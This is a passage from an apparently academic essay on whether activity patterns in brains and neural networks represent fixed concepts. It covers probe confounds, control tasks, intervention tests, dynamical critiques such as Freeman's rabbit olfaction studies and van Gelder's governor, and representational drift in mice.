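Even if a classifier relies on the same information as the brain, a researcher may misidentify that information. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to distinguish the activity evoked by pictures of living and non-living things. By coincidence, all the living things are small and all the non-living things are large. A colleague who later finds only the pictures and the recordings notices the difference in size and trains a classifier for that instead. The second classifier picks out the same patterns as the first and works just as well, so researchers can't tell from the data whether the patterns represent life or size.

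The obvious remedy is a new experiment with large animals and small objects. Gessell and colleagues agree that this is the right approach in practice, but say that some other category could always fit the new pictures too. That is true of any finite set of evidence, so it isn't a special objection to decoding. It does mean that how well the evidence supports a concept label depends on which rival labels the examples rule out.

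The classifier's mistakes are also hard to interpret. Suppose the first classifier labels a cow "non-living". The brain may have mistaken the cow for an object, it may have correctly registered that the cow is large, or the classifier may have erred. A reviewer suggested checking whether participants' brain activity matches their answers on trials where they answer wrongly. Gessell and colleagues reply that people also answer wrongly because they are tired or press the wrong button, but admit that this does not refute the suggestion.

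Classifiers that choose between two categories also ignore whatever the categories share. If a classifier separates dogs from cats by how friendly they are, it will label a friendly teddy bear "dog" with high confidence. A rabbit that is as friendly as it is aloof will score midway between "dog" and "cat", although it has far more in common with both animals than the teddy bear does. Adding a third category for "neither" helps, but then the researcher has to work out what the classifier uses to recognise "neither".

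The coincidence between living and small things was a made-up example, but real photo collections contain many like it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied concept vectors for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, in the image classifier ResNet-50. For each kind, they trained a linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. On new images, the probes were right 81% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

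They ran each probe on more images without the object until it had wrongly labelled 50 of them as containing it. They then trained a second probe to tell these 50 images from ordinary images without the object. The second probe for "horse", for example, was trained without any images of horses. Yet the second probes were right 74% of the time on the original task. Most of the first probes' success could therefore have come from things that accompany the object, such as roads in pictures of cars.

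The two probes' vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%. Part of that drop may come from the network itself, since objects in random scenes are unusual inputs for it too. But the accuracy of probes trained with outlines of the objects fell only from 63% to 59%, so the ordinary probes' reliance on the background probably explains much of their drop.

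Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the vectors partly capture their concepts. More than a hundred of ResNet-50's 1,000 categories are dog breeds. Moving an activation along the "dog" vector raised the predictions for these breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most other categories. ResNet-50 stayed the same throughout, so these results show that the vectors were partly mislabeled from the start and are no evidence that the network's patterns change their meaning.

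### Probes that memorise

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Suppose it has to classify each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. Many words almost always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word from its activation could memorise which part of speech goes with each word. The network would then only need to represent which word it is processing, not the word's part of speech.

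Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "the" as an adjective. The tags follow no rule, so a probe can only learn them by memorising them word by word. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the random tags is its selectivity. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with 45 possible tags:

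| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes appear equally good until they are trained on meaningless labels. Selectivity can also change which layer appears to matter. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. The first layer may have this small advantage because it makes the word easier to identify.

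Later researchers questioned what the random tags measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a language model with random weights. If memorising depended only on the probe, the choice of model should have made no difference. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule does worse on this measure, even if it is just as accurate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers never settled how complex a probe may be.

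### Information, use and misrepresentation

A selective probe may still decode something that the network ignores. To check, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output responds. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds such interventions into three conditions that philosophers commonly place on representation: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as parts of a theory of representation that philosophers can develop in different ways.

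The first condition holds if a probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on. The second is harder to test because nobody knows how the later layers decode the property. Harding uses a family of plausible probes as stand-ins for those layers, such as all successful linear probes that are no larger than necessary. The intervention must lower every one of these probes' confidence about the property while leaving the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the network then performs its task worse, it was using the information.

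The model's performance also has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If the model represents whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two verbs closer to 50% each. If the model instead starts to prefer "was" over "were" by 99% to 1%, the intervention has damaged something else.

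An earlier method, used by Elazar and co-workers in 2020, comes close to this test. They removed a property from a language model's activations by iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe, deletes the part of every activation that the probe responds to, and repeats this with new probes until they can no longer detect the property. For the film reviews, one round is enough. The probe has weights (1, 0), so the procedure sets the first number to zero. Positive reviews at (2, 1) and negative ones at (−2, 1) both end up at (0, 1), and no probe can tell them apart. If the network still recommends the right films, it wasn't using this information.

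Harding sees two shortcomings in the method. It only prevents linear probes from recovering the property, and in real networks a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover it. It may also remove too much. Suppose the network computes a score for a review's length with the weights (1, 1). For a positive review, that score falls from 3 to 1 when the first number becomes zero, so any change in the output might come from the lost information about length. To measure how much harm deletion does in general, Elazar and co-workers compared their results with the effect of deleting an equally large random part of the activations. A later method, AlterRep, gives finer control over which value of the property the activation encodes.

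The third condition concerns errors. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. On Harding's account, the researcher should shift the activation until the stand-in probes classify the word as a noun, without changing other properties, and then run the rest of the model. If BERT now rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. This test offers a solution to the puzzle about the cow because it distinguishes an error in the network from an error in the probe.

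None of the three conditions requires a concept to have the same pattern everywhere. Harding treats the whole set of activations that a task produces as the vehicle, because a single activation carries information only relative to a way of decoding the set. The activations can carry information about a concept even when it has synonyms, meaning several patterns that stand for it. Suppose positive film reviews produce either (2, 1) or (−2, 5), and negative ones produce (−2, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) and a constant of −1 scores these 2, 2 and −2, so it labels them all correctly. Homonyms, where one pattern has more than one meaning, are more of a problem, but only if both meanings occur in the task. If weather reports also produce (2, 1), this doesn't affect a task that contains only film reviews.

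The test of whether a network uses a concept works one input at a time and also applies only to the task. But it must cover every pattern that stands for the concept in that task. If two patterns stand for the concept and the intervention removes only one, the network can still use the other, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it never used the concept.

Misrepresentation requires a rule for what each pattern normally stands for, since otherwise no activation could be wrong. The rule must allow for occasional mismatches between a pattern and the facts. If a positive review is sarcastic and produces the activation (−2, 1), the pattern still stands for "negative", and the network has misrepresented the review. For Harding's purposes, this fixed correspondence has to hold across the inputs of one task, and a claim about another task or network requires new tests.

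### How flexible may the mapping be?

Decoding relies on a mapping from patterns to concepts, and some flexibility in that mapping is harmless. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. Decoding worked because a systematic mapping links the two notations. Its success therefore didn't show that the numbers were encoded in the notation used to describe them.

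Successful decoding shows even less if there are no limits on the mapping. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label ten two-dimensional activations "present" or "absent". A lookup table with an entry for each activation can produce any of these labelings, so we learn nothing about the network from finding one that matches a given set of labels. If no three of the points are on one line, a linear probe can produce only 92 of the labelings, so a match is at least a little surprising.

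Requiring a probe to be linear restricts it less as the number of dimensions grows. With 1,024 numbers in each activation, a linear probe can produce every possible labelling of up to 1,025 examples, unless the points line up in special ways. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their probes could perfectly separate the 100 training images for all 148 concepts, so they could tell which probes had found a regularity only by testing them on new images.

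Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result for methods that intervene on a network to try to show that it carries out a particular algorithm, such as "check whether the first two shapes match, then whether the last two do". Researchers map each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network's internal state. They then replace that part with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Many researchers allow only linear mappings, but the definition of a match does not require mappings to be linear.

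According to the theorem, with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, so that no information about the input is lost. Every output must be reachable from some activation at each layer. The network must have enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, and it must perform the task correctly. The first three assumptions seem to hold at least approximately for language models. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then identify the input from the activation and bring about whatever output the algorithm requires.

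In their experiments, such mappings also worked on networks that could not perform the task. One task was to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The correct answer here is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned. Sutter and colleagues tested it on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear mapping, swapping the variable between sentences had the predicted effect almost every time, even in models whose weights were still random.

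Linear mappings, by contrast, came close to a perfect match in the largest model only after full training, and they improved roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding from this that the linear mapping finds the real representation. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may have learned part of it.

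Another of their experiments suggests a better safeguard, which is to test the mapping on sentences with names that did not appear in training. The non-linear mapping failed this test, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names instead of a general rule about who gives and who receives. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples and apply it to others.

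These results limit what both sides can say about a fixed correspondence. Suppose a probe for positivity fails on reviews of horror films, and its defender fits a new mapping for those reviews, then another for the ones on which that mapping fails. If this can go on without limit, no result could count against the claim that the network represents positivity. The opposite claim, that the pattern for positivity changes with context, is equally untestable if a researcher may choose a new pattern for every review. But a rule such as "in reviews of horror films, the first number has the opposite sign" can be tested on horror reviews that weren't used to find it. Rules that match up patterns recorded from a brain at different times can be tested the same way.

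### The dispute over the word "representation"

"Represents" can mean that a property is decodable, that the system uses it, or that the system can be wrong about it, so some critics want neuroscientists to define the word more strictly or stop using it. In *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa name Favela and Machery, and Baker and colleagues, among those who complain that the word's ambiguity causes confusion.

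Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa agree that the word is ambiguous, but argue that neuroscience can't yet do without the ambiguity. In their view, a scientific concept is partly defined by the kind of knowledge researchers want from it. "Neural representation" is supposed to help explain how nervous systems perceive, remember and decide. Nobody yet knows whether a successful explanation will refer to single neurons, whole networks or dynamical processes, or which properties of the environment will matter. A strict definition now would rule out some of these possibilities without evidence.

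They illustrate the point with the retina. Pressing on a closed eye makes people see spots of light, because neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Neuroscientists still say that these neurons represent light, because only their response to light helps explain vision. A classifier could accurately decode pressure from these neurons, even though detecting pressure is not their function.

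Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa don't accept every use of the word "representation". They object, for example, to using it for professional gain or in work that doesn't help explain cognition. A reader of their article made the more basic objection that measuring firing rates could never reveal meaning, and that neuroscientists should therefore describe causes and correlations without talking about representation.

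That objection matters only for some uses of probing. Harding deliberately leaves open whether a network's states mean anything independently of human interpretation, and defines representation relative to a task that the researcher chooses. Engineers building a monitor for dangerous requests can do the same, so Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's dispute with their critics does not affect the monitor. The dispute does matter for a paper that reports that a model "represents" danger when its experiments show only that a probe can decode it.

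## Why do dynamical theorists doubt that patterns stand for things?

Many theorists who favour dynamical accounts of the brain distrust the idea that a pattern of activity stands for something. Some say that brains don't represent anything, so a probe's label would be wrong however accurate the probe is. Others accept representations but hold that the pattern for a thing depends on its context, so a probe could work in one context and fail in another. Still others hold that trajectories of activity represent things, so a probe that reads a single moment could miss the representation.

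### Smells in the rabbit brain

The best-known evidence comes from the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives signals from the nose. In *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world*, Skarda and Freeman (1987) compared recordings from rabbits with models of the brain based on the digital computer. They write that in those models, "each distinct semantic property must be associated with a distinct physical property", whatever the context. They had originally hoped to find support for this, the strictest form of fixed correspondence.

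Five thirsty rabbits each had a grid of 64 electrodes covering about a fifth of the surface of the left olfactory bulb. They learned to lick in response to one odour, which was followed two seconds later by water, and only to sniff in response to another, which was followed by no water. Each rabbit had 18 sessions, with ten trials of each odour per session.

When a rabbit inhaled, the voltage at all 64 electrodes rose and fell in the same wave, but the wave was stronger at some electrodes than at others. Only this spatial pattern of strengths, or amplitudes, distinguished the odours. In four of the rabbits, a statistical classifier given the 64 amplitudes from each inhalation could tell which odour was present far more accurately than by chance. It failed in the fifth rabbit, which had also failed to learn to tell the odours apart. This match suggests that the classifier detected something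 the animals relied on, although one rabbit's failure is weak evidence.

The information was not confined to any particular group of electrodes. Skarda and Freeman inferred that every neuron in the olfactory bulb takes part in recognising every odour, and that any fifth or so of the bulb's output is enough to identify an odour.

*The Physiology of Perception* (Freeman, 1991) explains why the bulb needs such patterns. Air swirls unpredictably through the nose, so each sniff of an odour excites a different selection of the receptors sensitive to it. Yet the bulb produced the same map of amplitudes every time, as long as the training stayed the same. Freeman proposes that learning strengthens the connections between neurons that the odour excites together. Afterwards, exciting any few of them quickly excites the rest, and they push the whole bulb into its pattern for that odour.

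In dynamical terms, the bulb has one attractor for each odour the animal has learned, and each attractor is a repeating cycle rather than a resting point. The inhaled air determines which attractor the bulb moves towards, and when the rabbit exhales, the bulb returns to irregular background activity. An unfamiliar odour leads to none of these attractors, so the activity stays irregular and the animal can tell at once that the smell is new. So far, the theory explains how a brain could *keep* a fixed correspondence even though its input is never the same twice.

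### What new training changed

The correspondence between patterns and odours lasted only until the training changed. When the researchers introduced a new rewarded odour, or stopped rewarding an old one, the entire set of patterns appeared to change.

Skarda and Freeman put the change at 7% of the variance between sessions within a stage of training, so it was small compared with the ordinary variation while the training stayed the same. But in the popular article four years later, Freeman writes that the map for an odour "changes strikingly" when its reward changes.

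Both descriptions could be right, because variance reflects every difference between patterns, including those unrelated to odours. Suppose a pattern consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for banana and −1 for mint. The second varies between −10 and 10 from session to session and carries no information about odours. If new training swapped the two values of the first number, it would change by only 2, while the second can change by up to 20. But a probe trained before the swap would now get every odour wrong. A figure like 7% therefore doesn't measure how much the code for odours changed. To measure that, a researcher would have to train a classifier before the change and apply it afterwards, as some later studies of representational drift do.

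Another experiment is stronger evidence against a fixed correspondence. In their reply to commentators, Skarda and Freeman describe rabbits that learned to respond to odour A because something unpleasant followed it. The rabbits then learned the same about odours B, C and D, and finally about A again. The bulb's pattern changed with each new odour, and when A returned, the bulb produced a new pattern instead of the original one. Skarda and Freeman concluded that the belief in unchanging memory traces reflects researchers' preconceptions more than how brains work.

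Perhaps some of the changes in the rabbits' patterns only show that labels such as "odour A" were wrong, as "black" was in the Othello network, where "mine" fitted better. The patterns were as closely related to the animal's response as to the odour, and one odour had distinguishable patterns at stages when it required different responses. A pattern might therefore stand for "a smell that means water", which would explain why it changed when the water stopped. But this doesn't explain why odour A had a different pattern when it returned, since it apparently had the same unpleasant meaning both times.

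Skarda and Freeman note that the experiment took weeks and that the background and context had changed by the end. They also think it highly unlikely that a rabbit could remember for so long that this was the same odour. If the rabbit had forgotten, it was in effect learning a new smell, and the old pattern should not be expected to return. Either way, the same odour under the same kind of training had two patterns at two times, so the correspondence between odour and pattern did not hold over the animal's lifetime.

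However, decoding still worked within each stage of training. The researchers could report that the pattern for an odour had changed only because a classifier could match patterns to odours at each stage. Their result is evidence against using an old decoder after new training, but it can't be evidence against decoding in general.

### Giving up the word "representation"

Freeman and Skarda nevertheless rejected representations altogether. *Spatial EEG Patterns, Non-linear Dynamics and Perception* (Freeman and Skarda, 1985) includes a section called "A retraction on 'representation'". Earlier recordings had seemed to show that the pattern for an odour persisted when the odour was absent, as if the animal held a "search image" of what it expected to smell. Better recordings did not show this, and Freeman and Skarda gave several reasons for dropping the term "representation" as well as the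 hypothesis.

One reason is that the word "representation" adds nothing. To say that the olfactory bulb has an attractor is to predict how the bulb and the animal will tend to behave from certain starting points, and calling the attractor a representation doesn't improve that prediction.

They also argue that nothing in the bulb could serve as a stored representation. An attractor is only a tendency, and the burst of activity it leads to appears after the stimulus, too late to help identify it. If the bulb compared each smell with stored templates, it would have to check every template before treating a smell as new, and animals respond to new smells too quickly for that.

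Finally, they say the meaning of a supposed representation is always in the observer's brain. The experimenter knows that the bottle contains banana oil and attaches the word "banana" to the rabbit's brain activity.

The arguments about templates and timing apply to items that a brain stores and looks up, which a probe doesn't require. It tests for a pattern that is present now and carries information that later stages could use, and the rabbits' bulbs did produce such patterns. The argument about the observer is harder to dismiss, because experimenters do choose the labels. But the labels don't determine whether later parts of the brain respond differently to two patterns, and researchers can test this by changing the patterns.

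The commentator Perkel asked how the rest of the brain could identify a familiar smell if the bulb had no unchanging pattern for it. Skarda and Freeman replied that the bulb's activity triggers a further change of state in the next region, which begins the selection of a response, but admitted that they did not yet know how this works. Without that explanation, they had shown that the brain's code for odours changes but had left open whether the brain needs a code at all.

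Another commentator, Barnden (1987), offers a way to keep representations in *Chaos, symbols, and connectionism*. Barnden concedes that the pattern for a learned odour varies somewhat with the context and the animal's existing state, but says the rest of the brain could still extract a symbol from a part of the pattern that doesn't vary. Barnden adds that such a part must exist for Skarda and Freeman's own model to work. Alternatively, the symbols could be a little fuzzy. A computer running a program is also a dynamical system when described in terms of its electronics, so a dynamical description of the brain doesn't rule out a symbolic one.

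Skarda and Freeman answered that letting a symbol's meaning depend on context removes what made symbols useful. Logic works on symbols that keep their meaning wherever they occur. Nobody had a theory of logical operations on context-dependent symbols, so the term "symbol" would lose the explanatory role it had in computer models.

This is a fair reply to someone who thinks the brain reasons by manipulating symbols. It is a weak objection to probing, because a probe doesn't perform logical operations on what it reads. A probe needs only Barnden's invariant part, which the rabbits' patterns had for as long as the training stayed the same.

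### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder reached a similar conclusion by considering the centrifugal governor, a device that James Watt adapted from windmills in the eighteenth century to keep steam engines at a steady speed. An engine that drives several looms slows down when someone connects another loom and speeds up when someone disconnects one. To counteract these changes, the engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms that carry metal balls. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. As the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

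In *What might cognition be, if not computation?* (1995), van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary one that solves the same problem by computation. The imaginary governor measures the engine's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two speeds differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the necessary change, adjusts the valve and starts again. To do these calculations, it needs an internal record of the speed. Watt's governor has no separate steps of measuring and calculating, and van Gelder argued that it has no representation of the speed either.

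Van Gelder described the arms with an equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, and the left-hand side is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, and the constant n converts it into the spindle's speed. The first term on the right is the outward push from the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity g on arms of length l, and the third is friction, with r setting its strength. Another equation describes how the engine's speed changes with the valve setting, which depends on θ, so the angle and the speed affect each other.

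When the arms hold a steady angle, the equation reduces to cos θ = (g/l) / (nω)². If the arms are about 54 centimetres long, g/l is 18. At a spindle speed nω of 5 radians per second, cos θ is then 18/25 = 0.72, so the arms settle at about 44 degrees. At 6 radians per second, cos θ is 18/36 = 0.5, so they settle at 60 degrees. If the speed jumps from 5 to 6, the arms are still at 44 degrees at first, so for a while the angle does not match the speed.

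In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel sets out van Gelder's reasons for denying that the angle represents the speed:

1. Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the notion has no use in explaining it.
2. Even if the angle correlates with the speed, a correlation is not enough for representation.
3. The angle doesn't properly correlate with the speed anyway, since it lags behind whenever the speed changes.
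4. The angle and the speed continuously determine each other, and this relationship is too subtle for the notion of one thing standing for another.

Van Gelder suggested that if a machine can control something so well without representing it, brains might too. The governor example doesn't prove that they do, so *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) defends the claim that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" as an open empirical hypothesis.

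Bechtel replies that the angle does represent the speed. On his account, a representation involves three things: what it represents, the state that carries the information, and a user that relies on this information. In the governor, these are the engine's speed, the angle of the arms and the steam valve. The angle does more than correlate with the speed, because the valve relies on the angle.

This also answers the point about explanations. Van Gelder himself says that the governor's arms rise when the engine speeds up, which closes the valve. Bechtel says that anyone who understands this description understands that the angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed, whether or not the description contains the word "representation".

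Bechtel argues that the lag makes the angle briefly inaccurate, but that representations can be inaccurate. A radiation alarm that has only ever given false alarms still represents radiation, because its purpose is to detect radiation. A state can also stand for something that it helps to change.

Another reply, in *Philosophy of Neuroscience*, is that the dynamical account leaves out why Watt put the arms in the governor. Bechtel explains that a flywheel's speed can't open a valve directly, so the arms turn it into a form that can.

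Van Gelder and Bechtel agree on how the governor works but disagree about what the word "representation" adds to the explanation. Bechtel thinks the word explains the governor's design. This makes representations very common, since any part that passes a measurement to another part has one. Bechtel accepts that the governor isn't a particularly interesting example.

It also isn't obvious that the angle stands for the speed rather than something else. Weinberger (2025) shows in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that the engine's speed still depends slightly on the workload, although most descriptions claim that the governor holds it constant. Weinberger thinks the governor is better understood as matching the supply of steam to the demand. When the engine is running steadily, each workload has its own valve setting and so its own angle. "Workload" therefore fits the angle as well as "speed"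 does, just as "living" and "small" could both fit the same brain patterns in Gessell and colleagues' example.

In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio object to the use of the governor as an example. They argue that some problems are "representation-hungry" and that the governor's is not, because the engine's speed is always present and acts on the arms directly. Someone planning next year's holiday has to take account of things that are absent or don't exist yet, which can't act on the brain in this way. Other representation-hungry problems require a response to things that have no physical feature in common, such as all the valuable objects in a room.

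Most concepts that researchers probe for are of this last kind. True statements don't share any particular words, and neither do deceitful ones. A network that responds to truth itself would have to represent very different inputs in a common internal form, which a probe for truth is meant to detect. The governor shows that some control needs no elaborate inner model, but it is a poor guide to networks that deal with such concepts.

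Not all dynamical explanations exclude representations. Zednik (2011) argues that some describe mechanisms with parts that can be identified and studied, so researchers may be able to find representations in those parts.

### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

A middle position came out of connectionism, the study of networks of simple connected units. Connectionists generally accept that patterns across many units represent things, but in the late 1980s Paul Smolensky used the example of coffee to argue that these patterns depend on context.

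Smolensky described a cup of coffee by a list of small features, such as an upright container, a hot liquid, a burnt smell and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the features of an empty cup leaves a representation of coffee as one finds it in a cup, because it still includes the brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the features of an empty can from those of a can of ground coffee leaves dry granules and no liquid. Smolensky therefore held that coffee has no single pattern, only a family of patterns that resemble each other.

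This is the same subtraction that researchers use to find concept directions. Take four features, in this order: hot liquid, burnt smell, brown liquid touching porcelain, and brown granules. The two subtractions could then give:

- coffee in a cup: (1, 1, 1, 0)
- coffee in a can: (0, 1, 0, 1)

The cosine between these directions is about 0.41, so they are far from identical. A probe could still detect both kinds of coffee by weighting only the burnt smell, the one feature they share. It would also respond to burnt toast, but testing it on labelled examples of toast could reveal this error.

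If patterns depend on context in the way Smolensky describes, a concept may be easy to read across contexts but hard to add by steering. For example, adding the direction for coffee in a cup to the pattern for an empty can would produce a pattern for a can of hot liquid touching porcelain, even though the can contains no porcelain.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, two defenders of the computer model, objected to connectionist representations in general. In Bechtel's summary, they argued that thought must be made of parts that can be recombined, because people who can think one thing can also think many related things. Someone who understands "the cup is on the can" also understands "the can is on the cup". This is easier to explain if "cup" is the same item in both thoughts than if it has a different pattern in each. Connectionists replied that a network could combine parts without storing them as separate,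 unchanging items.

Smolensky's example also depends on the small features keeping their meaning when the container changes. "Burnt smell" has the same place in the list for the cup and the can, and it means the same in both. If its meaning changed too, the subtraction would have no clear interpretation. The pattern for a large concept can therefore vary with context while the smaller features keep fixed meanings. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks contain such features.

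### Words as cues

Jeffrey Elman gave context a larger role. In 1990 he trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in short sentences built from 29 words. The network received no information about grammar, but its states came to form separate groups for nouns and verbs and, among the nouns, for living and non-living things.

The network's state after a given word also depended on the words before it. "Boy" produced a slightly different state in each context, but these states stayed close together.

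In later articles, from 2004 and 2009, Elman proposed that people may not need a mental dictionary in which each word has a stored meaning. A word could instead act as a cue that changes the mind's state, with an effect that depends on the state the mind is already in. For example, readers expect something like "the brakes" after "the mechanic checked", but something like "the spelling" after "the journalist checked". Similarly, the same input sent the two-attractor system described earlier to different end points, depending on where the system started.

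If Elman is right, looking for a single activation for each word is a mistake. But concept probes allow a word's activation to vary. They assume that some property of the state the word produces, such as being about a living thing, shows up in a consistent way, and Elman's groups of states are evidence that it can.

A recurrent network's weights stop changing once training ends, so if it reaches exactly the same state twice, it makes the same prediction both times, however it got there. The same word can still lead to different states in different contexts. Transformers are more complicated because their later layers also draw on activations at earlier words, so the same activation at a word could contribute to different outputs in different texts.

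### States, paths and populations

Even van Gelder did not always deny representations. In 1995, he and Port wrote that dynamical models leave plenty of room for them, and that states, attractors and trajectories could all be representations. Bechtel takes this as a sign that the real disagreement is about the format of representations. On this reading, dynamical theory adds new kinds of representation to those cognitive scientists already knew, including ones that change as the system evolves.

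The governor shows that a trajectory can carry information that a single state can't. Just after the spindle's speed has jumped from 5 to 6, the arms are still at 44 degrees, so anyone who decodes the speed from the angle alone will get 5. But the arms have begun to accelerate outwards, at about 5.5 radians per second per second. Putting the angle, its velocity of zero and this acceleration into van Gelder's equation gives the correct speed of 6.

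A researcher who suspects something similar in a brain or a language model can train a probe on several successive states instead of one. The pattern is then a path through those states, but the probe still works only if the same path goes with the same concept in new cases. Even if the probe succeeds, the system may not use the path. The governor doesn't, because its valve responds only to the angle.

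In *Two views on the cognitive brain* (2021), David Barack and John Krakauer compare two ways of explaining the brain. The first is named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes and the connections between neurons. On this view, researchers explain a mental ability by identifying particular neurons, what each one computes and which others it sends signals to. The second is named after John Hopfield, who is known for a network that stores memories as attractors. On this view, researchers treat the activity of a whole population of neurons as a point in a space, and explain mental abilities by movements within such spaces and transformations between them. Barack and Krakauer think the Hopfieldian view explains cognition better.

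Freeman and Skarda called their own position "neo-Sherringtonian" because it grew out of research on neurons. By Barack and Krakauer's definitions, it is closer to the Hopfieldian view, since it explains smell by attractors that involve the entire olfactory bulb. But Barack and Krakauer describe the spaces in the Hopfieldian view as representational, so they accept much of Freeman and Skarda's picture of the brain while still using the word "representation".

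Training a probe is Hopfieldian in that it treats an activation as a point in a space and tests which side of a boundary the point is on. Barack and Krakauer's argument therefore supports reading concepts from many units together, but not assuming that the boundary stays fixed. The rabbits' odour patterns were also population states, yet they shifted when the training changed.

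## What does drift in brain recordings show?

Freeman's rabbits had new patterns for old odours after their training changed. More recent recordings show representational drift, in which patterns change even though the animals have nothing new to learn and their behaviour stays the same.

Drift is the most direct evidence against the idea that activity patterns stand for the same concepts throughout a system's lifetime. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the changes are real and whether anything about the neurons' combined activity stays the same.

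### How researchers measure drift

To measure drift, researchers have to record the same neurons repeatedly for weeks. Some implant electrodes and recognise each neuron by the shape of its electrical pulses. Others use mice whose neurons contain a protein that glows more brightly when the neuron is active. They film the neurons through a window in the skull and match them from day to day by position and appearance.

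*Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) lists four changes that researchers count as drift. A cell's responses on different days may become less alike, its preferred stimulus may change, it may stop being active while other cells become active, or a decoder fitted on one day may do worse on later days. A decoder is the same kind of classifier as a probe, so the last change suggests that an old probe may also become less accurate if the activity it reads drifts.

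As with the film reviews, a second decoder fitted to the later day's recordings shows whether the information is still there. If it fails too, the information may be gone or the recording may have deteriorated.

Neurons also respond differently from one minute to the next, and this ordinary variation can look like drift. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, correct for it with an index:

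drift = (W − B) / (W + B)

W is the correlation between a neuron's responses to the same stimulus within one session, and B is the correlation between sessions. A neuron with W = 0.8 and B = 0.4 has an index of 0.33. A noisier neuron with 0.4 for both has an index of 0, because its responses are as consistent across weeks as within an hour.

### Mazes, odours and films

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, filmed neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of five mice for up to a month. The mice had already learned to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality, turning left if the walls at the start were white and right if they were black, and they rarely made mistakes. The task requires the posterior parietal cortex; silencing it in other mice reduced correct turns from about 85% to just above chance.

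On any given day, about 29% of the active neurons distinguished the two kinds of trial, but this group kept changing. Only about 2% of these neurons made the distinction every day the researchers could identify them.

Changes in how the mice ran could not alone explain the drift. The researchers fitted a model to each neuron that predicted its activity from the mouse's position and running, the type of trial and the rewards, then applied the model to other days. If only the running had changed, the model would still have worked. But after about 20 days, a neuron was more likely to have lost or changed its relationship to the task than to have kept it. Only about 7% of the neurons still had a consistent relationship after 10 to 20 days.

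Only 4.7% of neurons switched from clearly preferring one type of trial to clearly preferring the other, while many more lost or gained a preference. A switch harms an old decoder more than a lost preference does. Suppose the decoder adds the activity of two neurons, each of which is 1 on white trials and −1 on black trials. If one neuron falls silent, the score on a white trial drops from 2 to 1, which still gives the correct answer. If that neuron switches sides instead, the score drops to 0, which favors neither answer. Driscoll and colleagues' old decoders got worse with time but stayed above chance over the intervals tested.

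The loss was more severe in the piriform cortex, which receives odour signals from the olfactory bulb. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2020), Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Every eight days, they presented four or eight odours, seven times each. The mice only had to smell them.

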